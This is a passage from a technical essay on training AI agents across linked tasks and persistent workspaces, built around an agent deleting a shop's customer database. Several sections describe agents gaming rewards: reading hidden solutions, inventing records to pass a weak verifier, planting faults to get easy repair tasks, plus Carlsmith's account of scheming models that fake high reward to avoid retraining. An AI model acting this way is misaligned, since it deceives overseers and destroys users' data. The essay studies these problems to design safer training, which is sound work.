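| EvoCode-Bench (Shen and colleagues) | 26 tasks, 227 rounds | Opus 4.6 scored 78.9% from correct earlier code, 44.0% from its own |
| FeatureArc (Wang and colleagues) | 73 tasks, 263 stages | 62.7% success at the first stage, 28.5% on the whole feature |
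| SlopCodeBench (Orlanski and colleagues) | 36 problems, 196 stages | Best agent passed all tests at 14.8% of stages and completed no problem |

These scores combine the agent's earlier mistakes with the difficulty of the later tasks. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two by giving agents the same later task twice, once on the developers' code and once on the agent's own earlier changes. This is close to the comparison in the formula for Cₜ, which continues the same policy in two copies of a sandbox. Over 1,996 pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own changes. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. The researchers found no disadvantage where the agent's code passed the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next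 task, so most of the gap came from things the agent had broken or never got working.

The sequence has this effect only if the damage carries over to later subtasks. The software part of *EvoArena* (2026) has 50 chains of tasks, but each step starts with code from the reference history, so an agent that ruined the project at one step would find it intact at the next.

The FeatureArc results also give rough estimates of p₁ and p₀. Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage and found that 72.6% of those that had passed the previous stage delivered the new behaviour, against 29.0% of those that had failed it. With those values, the threshold for q in the disk task would rise from 4% to about 9%. Failing a stage is different from deleting a file, but the figures show that agents often fail a dependent task even when earlier work is sound, and sometimes complete it despite faults in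 that work.

### Training on successive tasks

The papers behind these benchmarks use them for evaluation. Tencent also uses FeatureArc's results to guide the development of its Hunyuan models. Other projects have trained agents on sequences of tasks. The closest to the design at the shop is Seq-RL, which Froger, Bettini and colleagues developed at Meta and describe in *No Reset* (2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on simulated phone tasks involving email, calendars and contacts. Each rollout starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, including its failures, and continues through six more tasks without a reset, so an earlier mistake in the phone's data is still there in later tasks.

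The text that the model writes during task i receives the reward

Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average of rᵢ₊₁, …, r₆)

where rᵢ is the reward for task i alone. The sixth task receives only its own reward. Seq-RL subtracts a baseline from these rewards but does not divide by a standard deviation, so the 50% threshold doesn't apply.

The weight on later tasks is small. Suppose the disk task were the first of six and kept its step penalty, although Seq-RL has none. If one of the five later tasks needed the database, deleting it would lower the first task's reward by 0.15 / 5 = 0.03. Skipping the check would save 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.034, so the agent would still earn more reward by deleting the database without checking. Checking would earn more only if at least two of the later tasks needed the database.

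After training, the model solved 42.0% of tasks in long sequences of software problems, a domain it had not trained on, up from 25.6%. Training on the same phone tasks one at a time gave 24.4%. Most of the improvement did not depend on rewards from later tasks. A model that trained on single tasks after the long saved session reached 41.3%. Removing only the 0.15 share for later tasks gave 39.1%, and Froger and colleagues call the difference limited evidence because the error ranges overlap. They also didn't design their tasks to depend on one another, and they measured success rather than deletions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method makes agents careful with data. It does show that training without resets between tasks is practical, at about 25,000 GPU-hours compared with 15,000 for single tasks.

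In Luo and colleagues' six-session shopping tasks, the sessions depend on one another more strongly, because the agent needs information it saved in earlier ones. A 4-billion-parameter model completed 11.6% of these tasks before training and 97.1% after training on them and three other kinds of task. Across all four kinds, the share of episodes in which it voluntarily saved information, retrieved it and used it rose from 8.0% to 20.9%. Later rewards can evidently teach a model to preserve its own notes, which is a different habit from preserving another person's files. *Connect the Dots* (2026) likewise applies reinforcement learning to long sequences in which the agent alternates between solving tasks and updating its notes about the environment.

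### Choosing the subtasks

If the developer's first message mentions the report, the agent knows the database will be needed, and it might learn to protect only what someone has mentioned and delete everything else. Hiding later requests avoids this, and FeatureArc keeps all future requirements private for a similar reason. The sequence of requests should also stay the same regardless of what the agent destroys. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), a controller selects what to disclose based on what the agent's workspace still lacks. That suits software development, but if a training controller dropped the report request whenever the database was missing, deleting the database would again have no consequence for the agent.

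The later subtasks also need to vary. If every one requires customers.db, an agent can maximize its return by protecting that file, or database files in general, while it deletes photographs, keys and contracts. A designer can vary the kind of file, its location and its later use, and keep some kinds out of training to test whether the agent protects those too. Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible goal state the same probability for this reason, but a designer who writes subtasks by hand will tend to cover the losses that are easiest to imagine.

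A later subtask may seem to depend on an earlier one when it doesn't. Tencent's team first tried splitting one feature request into stages, but the stages behaved largely like separate tasks. In the benchmark of Pan and colleagues, which draws on real project histories, 55 of the 200 later tasks did not depend on earlier ones. The designer can test for dependence by running a reference solution in two sandboxes, one with the file and one without. The solution should pass only in the sandbox that has the file.

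The delay before the follow-up also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied reports of file damage by agents. Among the reports that included when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately and 10% only later. Some follow-ups should therefore come long after the deletion. Discounting weakens the effect of these late follow-ups. In the disk task, with γ = 0.99 and a delay of 100 turns, q would have to exceed about 11%. The agent is also unlikely to connect the failed report with its own earlier command. In FeatureArc, agents failed to notice an earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed one. Credit assignment, the part of the algorithm that determines which earlier actions a reward reinforces, therefore has to make that connection.

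### Hoarding and other shortcuts

An agent that expects unknown requests can protect itself by keeping everything. It might refuse to delete old logs, or copy the customer database to several folders. On a nearly full disk, the copies defeat the purpose of the first task, and extra copies of customer records are a privacy risk even when there is plenty of space. The reward for the report is the same with one copy or five, so it doesn't discourage this. Some follow-ups should therefore need free space, or ask the agent to erase a customer's records everywhere.

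Retained files can also mislead the agent later. Froger and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a script to fetch at most 130 contacts. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across three models, runs with scripts that assumed a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with scripts that checked that they had retrieved everything. The comparison doesn't control for task difficulty.

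A subtler shortcut is to save the answer instead of the data. If the usual follow-up is a report on last month's customers, the agent can compute the report, keep a file of a few kilobytes and delete the 12-gigabyte database. It earns both rewards even though the shop has lost its records. Questions about different months, individual customers and changes to the records make this shortcut harder, since no small summary would answer them all.

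Persistence can also make a loophole more valuable. Froger and colleagues ran a pilot with a misconfigured container, and agents discovered during early tasks that they could read the correct solutions from hidden project history. By the third task, their success rate was 100%. The exploit never appeared when each task started afresh. Training on such a sequence would reward the discovery at every later task.

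### Hiding the last subtask

If every episode consists of the disk task and one report, the agent can delete the database without penalty once it has delivered the report. The one-legged robot similarly learned to exploit a known ending by throwing itself forward at the end of each episode. Adding a third task only delays the problem, because the agent can learn that nothing follows it.

A random number of subtasks removes the fixed ending. Suppose that after each subtask another follows with probability p, and that each one needs the database with probability d. The expected later reward that depends on the database is then

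dR(p + p² + p³ + …) = dRp / (1 − p)

If another subtask follows each one with probability p = 0.8, an average of four more remain, however many the agent has already done. Each later subtask has a probability d of needing what the agent might destroy. If such a subtask earns a reward of R = 1 and caution lowers reward by c = 0.04, caution raises expected reward when d exceeds 1%. If all attempts in a group share the same sequence of subtasks and the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, training favors caution only if at least one dependent subtask follows in more than half of the groups, which requires a d above 25%. A random number of subtasks with a fixed maximum, such as five, is less effective because an agent that counts them knows that the fifth is the last.

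In practice, episodes always have a maximum length, because training systems limit the number of turns and the amount of text a model can process. An agent that has used nearly all its turns can infer that little will follow, whatever the value of p. The designer can make the turn count less informative by setting the limit well above the length of most episodes and by not showing the agent how many turns remain. The wording of requests can also reveal that an episode is ending. If the developer in the sandbox says thank you only after the final task, an agent could learn to be careful only until it is thanked.

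## Environments whose state carries over between episodes

Even if a designer hides the last subtask, the reset at the end of the episode undoes whatever the agent destroyed. The designer can avoid this with persistent state, meaning files, databases or memory that the training system does not restore between episodes. Each episode then ends when the verifier scores it, and the next begins on the same disk. An agent that deleted customers.db in one episode would have to work without it in the next.

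Robotics researchers developed many of the methods for training this way because resets required human labour. A simulator can restore its starting state instantly, but when a real robot knocks an object off its table, a person has to pick it up. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Leave no Trace* that data collection stops while the robot waits. They wanted to save labour rather than protect data, but both aims require an agent that avoids states it can't get out of.

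### Learning to return to the start

Leave No Trace trains two policies in one environment. The forward policy attempts the task and earns the usual task reward. The reset policy tries to bring the environment back to a starting state, and earns more reward the closer it gets. They take turns as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The learner computes Q_reset(s, a), its estimate of the reward the reset policy would collect after that action. If a successful return earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this is the probability of getting back.
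3. If the estimate is above a threshold, Q_min, the action goes ahead. If it is lower, the method performs an early abort, which blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy.
4. When the attempt ends, with or without an abort, the reset policy tries to restore the starting state.
5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the method requests a hard reset, which on a real robot means that a person restores the environment.

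In the disk task, no reset policy could recreate the customer records, so a well-trained estimate for the command that deletes them would be close to zero. The method would block that command but allow the agent to delete the build cache, because another build restores it.

However, the estimate has to come from experience. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. The agent would therefore have to lose some databases first, and each loss would have to last long enough for the reset policy to try to repair it and fail.

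They tested the method in simulation. In a small grid, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, ordinary training used a hard reset after every episode. The method used half as many and eventually earned the same reward, although it learned more slowly. In a task where a robot runs along a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and earned substantially more reward, perhaps because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom.

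Estimates for unfamiliar states can be badly wrong, so the main experiments used 20 separately initialized networks and aborted if any gave a value below Q_min. With only one network, the puck-pushing agent failed to learn and still needed many hard resets.

Another experiment shows why removing resets isn't enough. A ball hangs on a string below a cup, and the agent earns reward while the ball is in the cup. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a forward policy alone, without resets. Once the agent had caught the ball, it earned the maximum reward by keeping the ball in the cup, so it stopped practising the catch. It failed when they started it with the ball hanging below the cup. An agent trained with Leave No Trace learned the catch without any hard resets, because its reset policy dropped the ball after each attempt. An agent that has cleared the shop's disk similarly has nothing left to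 practise until the disk fills up again.

The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad. Eysenbach and colleagues note that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach, and suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty. A training system for software agents would likewise need to penalize losing a database more than losing a cache.

### Two measures of success without resets

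*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines the general problem. The environment draws a starting state once and then runs continuously. At each step t, the learning algorithm uses all the data so far to produce an action aₜ and a policy πₜ, which is its best current estimate of how to do the task. The action can come from a policy other than πₜ, because the agent may need to explore or set up another attempt.

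They propose two measures. Deployed policy evaluation tests each πₜ from a fresh starting state and adds up its shortfall from the best policy π*:

D = Σₜ ( J(π*) − J(πₜ) )

Here J is the expected return from a fresh start, and a lower D is better. Continuing policy evaluation is the average reward during training itself:

C = lim (1/h) E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_h ] as h → ∞

Only C, the second measure, directly counts the loss of the database. Suppose an agent deletes customers.db in its first hour and then fails at customer reports for a month. Each failure lowers C. To measure D, the evaluator tests the policy in a fresh copy of the shop where the database still exists, so the deletion affects D only if it slows learning. A developer who trains agents in persistent workspaces but tests them in clean ones could easily miss the damage.

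To allow for occasional help, the formalism has an outside intervention return the environment to a starting state with probability ε at each step, or every 1/ε steps on average. Ordinary training typically resets every 100 to 1,000 steps. Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, EARL, has six simulated robot environments and resets them every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table gives the final success rates from a fresh start on three of them.

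| Training method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and backward policies, rare resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL, which chooses useful starting states, rare resets | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Standard algorithm, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ranking depends on the measure. In the mug task, the standard algorithm with rare resets earned an average reward of 0.012 per step during training, compared with 0.005 for the forward and backward policies. It could keep collecting reward by staying at the goal, which raised this average but gave it little practice.

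Training without frequent resets made successful policies more robust. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from random positions, performance fell by 37.4% for the frequently reset policy, 14.3% for the forward and backward policies and 2% for VaPRL. The agents trained with rare resets had already encountered many unusual states.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that EARL still relies on external resets. It also concludes that experiments in continuing environments have mainly shown how difficult the problem is and have not demonstrated long-range credit assignment, which an agent would need to connect a failed report with a deletion many tasks earlier.

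### Learning when to ask for a reset

Leave No Trace detects that an agent is stuck when it repeatedly fails to return. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to recognize unrecoverable states directly. Their method, PAINT, requests a reset as soon as the classifier's estimated probability that the current state is recoverable falls below 0.5. It also uses the classifier to penalize actions that lead to unrecoverable states.

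The classifier learns from labels that a person provides during each reset. Labelling every state would take too long, but every state after an unrecoverable one is also unrecoverable, so the person only needs to find the first unrecoverable state. Binary search finds it in about log₂ T checks for a record of T states. If a coding agent's sandbox saved a snapshot after each of 83 turns, a reviewer could find the command that destroyed the data by inspecting about seven snapshots.

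In a maze with trenches that the agent could not leave, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels to cover 200,000 states. It requested 80 resets on the mug task and 124 on the peg task, roughly one every 25,000 steps, and the requests became less frequent during training. Xie and colleagues report up to 15 times fewer interventions than with earlier methods. They also warn that the classifier may misclassify unrecoverable states as recoverable if the agent first encounters them late in training, which would delay the request for help.

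The maze classifier correctly marked the route to the goal as recoverable, but it marked everywhere else as unrecoverable, including places the agent could have left. This error helped in the maze, where the agent had no reason to go anywhere else. A file agent that made the same mistake might refuse to touch any file it had not handled in training.

PAINT also assumes that the best policy visits only states from which the agent could return to the start. The disk task breaks this assumption because the agent can't free 6 gigabytes without deleting old logs, which it can't recreate. The designer would have to accept a machine without the logs as a starting state but reject one without the database. The designer must therefore still decide which losses matter, as when writing a check in the verifier.

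### When mistakes are permanent

Many learning algorithms come with a proof that they will eventually perform well. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that these proofs tend to assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other. In an ergodic environment, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. An environment is not ergodic if the agent can crash a helicopter or delete the only copy of a database.

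They define a policy as δ-safe if the agent could be recalled at a random time T and still get home with probability at least δ:

E[ P(reach s₀ from S_T using π_r) ] ≥ δ

Here s₀ is the home state, S_T is the state at the time of recall, and π_r is a return policy. The expectation covers the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works, so a single return policy has to work well enough across all the possibilities. Suppose the agent can restore the database only by wiping one of two drives, and doesn't know which one holds the backup. Whichever drive holds it, the agent could restore the database by wiping the other, but it has only an even chance of choosing correctly.

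Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. They instead impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their algorithm first finds the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that keeps a lower bound on the probability of return above δ. The resulting policy is safe according to the agent's beliefs, but the stricter condition may rule out useful exploration.

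An agent with no prior knowledge can't guarantee even that much. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell them apart without trying one. Periodic resets solve this by making a wrong choice recoverable. For environments without resets, the researchers let the agent ask a mentor what to do.

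*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures an agent's success by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, even though its average risk per step is small. The paper proves that an agent that asks a mentor for help less and less often can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor never errs. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk compared with the mentor's falls to zero.

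The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. In the long run, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of questions both approach zero. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). With n = 10, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

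Both results also assume that the mentor's advice in one situation remains nearly as good in similar situations. File names alone would be a poor measure of similarity, since customers_old.db might be a spare copy and customers.db the only copy of its data.

In training, the operator can usually undo mistakes by restoring a snapshot, but must decide what to restore and when.

### Persistent workspaces for software agents

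Some training systems for language-model agents already keep part of the environment's state from one task to the next. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen et al., 2026) trains agents on Android phones hosted in the cloud. A full reset takes several minutes, so the system usually only returns the phone to the home screen after an episode. Files and clipboard contents can remain, and even a full reset cannot withdraw a post on social media. The researchers periodically restore the phones completely because accumulated changes could otherwise make a fixed set of tasks trivial.

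In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) used networks of containers in which a 7-billion-parameter model searched for storage space to take over. They replaced a network only when the model had filled it or damaged it beyond use. The table compares both systems with Froger and colleagues' Seq-RL, which starts each rollout from a long saved session.

| System | What carries over | When the state is replaced | How far credit extends |
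|---|---|---|---|
| Phones (Beechey and colleagues) | Files, clipboard, online accounts | At periodic full resets | To the end of the current task |
| Storage search (Dodgson and colleagues) | The whole container network | When it is full or unusable | To the end of the current run |
| Seq-RL (Froger and colleagues) | Conversation, files, app data | After six further tasks | To later tasks among those six |

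When state carries over between episodes, damage to the workspace remains until it is repaired. Beechey and colleagues make repair partly the agent's job. Before a task, the agent may have to set up what the task requires, such as a file. Afterwards, it may have to restore a neutral state, for example by deleting a file it created. They tested this on eight tasks, four of which included a clean-up phase. The agent got better at setting up and cleaning up, and its success on the main tasks was about the same as with standard resets.

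However, the next task's setup can hide a loss. If the agent had deleted the shop's database and the next task began by creating a new one with sample records, the report would still succeed and the deletion would have no consequences for the agent. Clean-up also gives the agent practice at deleting files, so the judge should check what the agent kept as well as what it removed.

Automatic replacement has a different weakness. An agent that loses only the database has to continue without it, while one that wrecks the whole workspace gets a new one. The designer could avoid this by replacing workspaces on a schedule that doesn't depend on their condition.

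Persistence also makes training slower and episodes harder to compare. Du and colleagues measured 920 seconds per trial. At that rate, fifty episodes could run in parallel in about 15 minutes, but running them one after another in a single workspace would take nearly 13 hours. A designer can run many workspaces at once, but they soon differ from one another, so the group's mean reward is no longer a fair baseline.

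Froger and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by having the initial model create the saved sessions once, before training. Each group of eight rollouts shares one session, so the rollouts remain comparable. However, the initial model succeeded at only about a quarter of the tasks in those sessions, and its mistakes stay in the saved sessions as the policy learns.

### Chaining snapshots

A designer who wants the workspace to reflect the current policy can use the final snapshot of one episode as the shared start of the next group. Robot training offers a precedent. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes earlier work by Gupta and colleagues, who chose tasks so that the state in which one ended could serve as the start of another. At the shop, a chain could work like this:

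1. The system starts eight containers from snapshot S₀, which includes customers.db, and gives each agent the disk task.
2. The verifier scores the eight attempts, and the learner updates the weights.
3. The system picks one of the eight final states at random, saves it as S₁ and discards the rest.
4. Eight new containers start from S₁, and each agent receives the next task, a report on last month's customers.

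This keeps the attempts within each group comparable while letting damage accumulate from group to group. Choosing the final state at random matters because always keeping the state from the highest-scoring attempt would favour states in which the agent had deleted the database. Those agents scored higher because they skipped the checks and so used fewer commands.

Suppose the first eight attempts split evenly, as in the earlier example, so that deletion has an advantage of +1 and checking −1. The system then has an even chance of choosing a snapshot without the database. Assume that an agent completes the report whenever the database exists, and fails otherwise:

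| Database in S₁ | Reward of each report | Group mean | Advantage of each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Losing the database halves the expected reward for the report, so an engineer might notice the drop in the training curves. But the first update has already reinforced the deletion, and the second doesn't change the weights. The agent therefore learns to delete the database exactly as it would have with a reset, even though the database now stays missing.

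The same cancellation occurs when the loss is only partial. If the missing database lowers every reward in the group by an amount L, the group mean falls by L as well:

(Rᵢ − L) − (m − L) = Rᵢ − m

A learned value baseline has a similar effect. Once it predicts low rewards from a damaged starting state, a failed report no longer counts as worse than expected. Until then, the failure counts against the agent, but the update discourages whatever the agent did while writing the report. It doesn't discourage the command that deleted the database, because the agent ran that command in an earlier episode.

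Training can reward dishonesty when an episode starts in a damaged workspace. Suppose seven agents report that the records are gone, while an eighth invents some and a weak verifier accepts them. If the honest reports get a reward of 0 and the invented one gets 1, the invented report has an advantage of about +2.65 when normalized across all eight. The verifier for a damaged workspace should therefore accept a clear statement that the data are missing as the correct response.

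The storage experiment by Dodgson and colleagues resembles the disk task. They kept a run for later training if it gained usable space, and gave every step of that run equal credit. Over 13 versions of the model trained on all the accumulated data, the average space it took over per test run rose from 5.2 to 25.6 gigabytes. Under their rule for keeping runs, a successful run that deleted a 12-gigabyte database would count as a gain, and the model would learn to copy it.

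The researchers argue that strategies which exploit the reward without helping the system persist will die out. But they acknowledge that selection depends only on the current environment, with "no explicit pressure toward temporal robustness". If a deletion made later runs fail, those runs would drop out of the training data, but the successful run containing the deletion would stay in. Their experiment measured storage and coding performance rather than lost data, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

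An agent can still learn to cope with a used workspace when state carries over between episodes but credit does not. Froger and colleagues trained on the same tasks with and without the long saved sessions, and average reward during training rose by 91% with them and by 3% without. The tasks were much harder after a long session, which left more to learn. However, the agent is not updated on its actions in the saved sessions, so training does not discourage any that caused damage. An agent trained this way might learn to check whether a database exists before using it without learning to avoid deleting it.

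### Carrying the loss back to the deletion

To discourage the deletion, the learner has to add later rewards to the return of the episode where it happened. The most direct way is to let each of the eight agents start the next episode from its own final state. Agents that deleted the database then receive a return of 0.99 + 0, while those that checked receive 0.95 + 1. This is the same comparison as with a dependent subtask. The two episodes now count as one for credit assignment, even if the system clears the conversation between them.

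The designer could also compare two branches by running one group of reports from a final state with the database and another from a final state without it. The difference between their mean rewards, here 1, estimates how much the deletion reduces later reward. The learner subtracts this difference from the returns of the attempts that deleted the database. The comparison takes 16 rollouts instead of eight. Testing all eight final states with full groups would take 64.

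An option that takes less compute is to add a learned estimate of the final state's value, as Pardo and colleagues do when a time limit interrupts an episode. In a chain, agents do fail at later reports when the database is missing, so the estimate can reflect how much a missing database reduces later reward, which it can't in training with resets. Looking one task ahead, if half of the next tasks are reports worth 1 and the rest don't need the database, the final state is worth 0.5 more with the database than without it. That is far more than the 0.04 that the agent gains by not checking.

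Learned estimates of future reward can be unreliable, which is one reason to stop counting reward past a certain point. When crashes interrupted episodes on their cloud phones, Beechey and colleagues found that assuming no future reward led to faster learning and higher success than using a learned estimate. Sharma and colleagues found that a simulated running robot learned much worse as resets became rarer, and traced the problem to long chains in which each value estimate depended on the next. Breaking the chain every 1,000 steps largely fixed this, but it did not help a simulated fish, which had to return to a useful starting position before it could practise again. These cutoffs make training more stable, but they limit how far back a later loss can count against the action that caused it.

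Waiting for real outcomes avoids errors in the estimate but delays the update. At 920 seconds per episode, following a deletion through ten more tasks would take over two and a half hours, and the policy may have changed many times by then. The designer therefore has to choose how many later episodes to count, and counting any of them gives the agent a reason to influence them.

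## Incentives created when rewards reach past one episode

An agent that is rewarded for later episodes has a reason to keep customers.db, and the same reason to do anything else that raises its reward in those episodes. Suppose again that half of the next tasks are reports that need the database, so keeping it adds 0.5 to the expected later reward. Suppose also that the agent can plant a small fault in the shop's website. The developer then asks the agent for a repair, which always succeeds, instead of a task that succeeds half the time, so the fault also adds 0.5. Because the return contains only the total reward, training would reinforce both acts equally.

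The agent could also leave finished answers on the disk, or get the developer used to asking for less. A reset at the end of each episode removes most of these opportunities, just as it removes the consequences of the deletion.

### A dilemma against a later self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test of whether a learning algorithm responds to such opportunities. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In their version, the agent plays against its own previous choice:

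| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more now and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should count only the present reward. A learner passes the test if it defects. If it mostly cooperates, it has responded to the effect on the next reward, which it was supposed to ignore.

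At the shop, the designer wants cooperation, because checking before deleting slightly lowers the reward now but helps a later task. An algorithm that passes the test would leave the database unprotected, while one that fails might protect it but might also plant the fault in the website.

Simple policy-gradient learners, which make rewarded choices more probable, almost always passed. They often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that keeps cooperating scores 0 and one that keeps defecting scores −1/2, so copying the high scorers can spread cooperation even though each learner is not trained on future rewards. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying. The researchers also tried a second policy-gradient learner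 as the outer loop, which adjusts the learners from outside. It produced cooperation when it added up rewards over several rounds, but not when it used the reward from one round at a time.

In 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop, Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each choice from past experience, mostly cooperated. An agent that tends to repeat its last action usually gets 0 when it cooperates, because it cooperated before, and −1/2 when it defects, because it defected before. Its reward estimates therefore partly reflect the long-run effect of each choice. This result depended on starting the agent in a cooperative state with an artificial memory of a defection that had gone badly. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect.

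### Swapping environments between learners

To suppress the cooperation, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, a method they call context swapping. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so cooperation no longer improves its own score relative to the others. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of the simple learners, although it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and copying after every step. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time.

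Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation, in which a system recommended news articles and its choices changed both the readers' interests and which readers came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also sped up the changes in its readers, and context swapping didn't noticeably reduce those changes. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable there because the copies of the environment diverge and then require different behaviour. Persistent workspaces diverge in the same way, so rotating coding agents among them might not work either. If it did work, it would also remove the agents' reason to keep the database.

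### The incentivized episode

These results show that what a designer calls an episode may differ from the period that training pressures the agent to care about. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls these the intuitive episode and the incentivized episode, respectively. The incentivized episode is the period after an action within which training directly punishes the model for ignoring consequences. Consequences outside that period don't affect the updates to the model's weights. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, and it may be far shorter.

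In the disk task with a reset, the task and the incentivized episode both last about 15 minutes, the mean trial length Du and colleagues measured. If the designer keeps the files and credits each action with the rewards of the next ten tasks, the incentivized episode grows to more than two and a half hours. Keeping the files without extending the credit, as in a chain of snapshots, doesn't lengthen the incentivized episode.

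However, persistent files can let an outer loop extend the credit. Suppose a company trains ten copies of an agent, each in its own persistent workspace, and every week keeps the copy with the highest recent reward. Copies that deleted their databases would fail at customer reports and tend to be dropped. The incentivized episode would then last up to a week, even if each return counted only 15 minutes of reward. The weekly selection would also tend to favor copies that had made their own later tasks easier.

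Carlsmith expects such outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than the weight updates, depending on the details. He is somewhat unsure which algorithms reward sacrifices across episodes, and recommends running experiments and inspecting the training process closely. The dilemma takes little compute, so it can be run as such an experiment before a long training run.

### Goals that reach past the episode

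Training could also produce a model with goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode. In Carlsmith's example, a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. A model that wants as many coins as possible over all time might earn just as much reward, and the updates would then not favour the time-limited goal. Carlsmith suggests that goals may lack time limits by default, since a model asked to solve a mathematics problem in five minutes might still care about the answer afterwards.

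A goal that extends past the episode gives the model a reason to influence its own training. If the model understands that rewards change its weights, it can foresee that an update might replace its goal. It might then earn high reward to avoid being changed, and pursue the goal once training ends. Carlsmith uses "scheming" only for models that do this as part of a plan to gain power for themselves or other AI systems. Training might even create long-term goals because they motivate the model to earn high reward.

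Carlsmith gives several reasons why training might work against goals that extend past the episode. Training pushes against sacrificing reward within the episode for a distant benefit. Before the model understands its situation, developers can deliberately offer such trades and penalize it for accepting them. Once it understands, a scheming model could recognize the offer and decline it. Training also changes the weights in small steps, and a slightly longer-term goal may bring none of the benefits of a full scheme. However, training tolerates some wasted effort, so a goal that reduces reward only slightly might survive.

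Linking episodes weakens the reply that training discourages sacrifices. An agent that gets credit for the next ten tasks earns more reward by giving some up now for a larger gain within those ten, so training encourages a trade that developers would otherwise penalize. Training still discourages sacrifices for anything later. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make goals that extend beyond them somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, but he describes part of this view as an intuition that is hard to justify. A model whose only goal is reward within the episode also becomes more dangerous as the episode gets longer. If the episode lasts a month, the model has an incentive to support any takeover of the reward process that would increase its reward within that month.

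Direct evidence on whether models seek reward beyond the episode is limited. Qi and colleagues trained a single reward-seeking model, which didn't appear to do so.

Wanting an agent to protect a real shop's data is awkward because the harm comes after the episode, and an agent that cares whether the shop has its records next year has a goal beyond the episode. Carlsmith notes a similar tension in training models to be harmless, since a developer wants a model to refuse help with a bomb even if nobody would set it off for a decade. A narrower aim may be enough. Carlsmith observes that a model could value honesty as a property of its answer without caring what the answer leads to. An agent could likewise follow a rule that its own commands never delete anything it can't restore, without wanting to control what happens next year.

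### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose the opposite of linked episodes. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest sum of present and expected later rewards. MONA favours the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and the approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not base the approval on what actually happens afterwards. The researchers prove that an agent trained this way gains nothing from controlling states or rewards after the current step. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

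MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods in each environment.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. MONA earned less measured reward but produced code that did better on separate high-quality tests.

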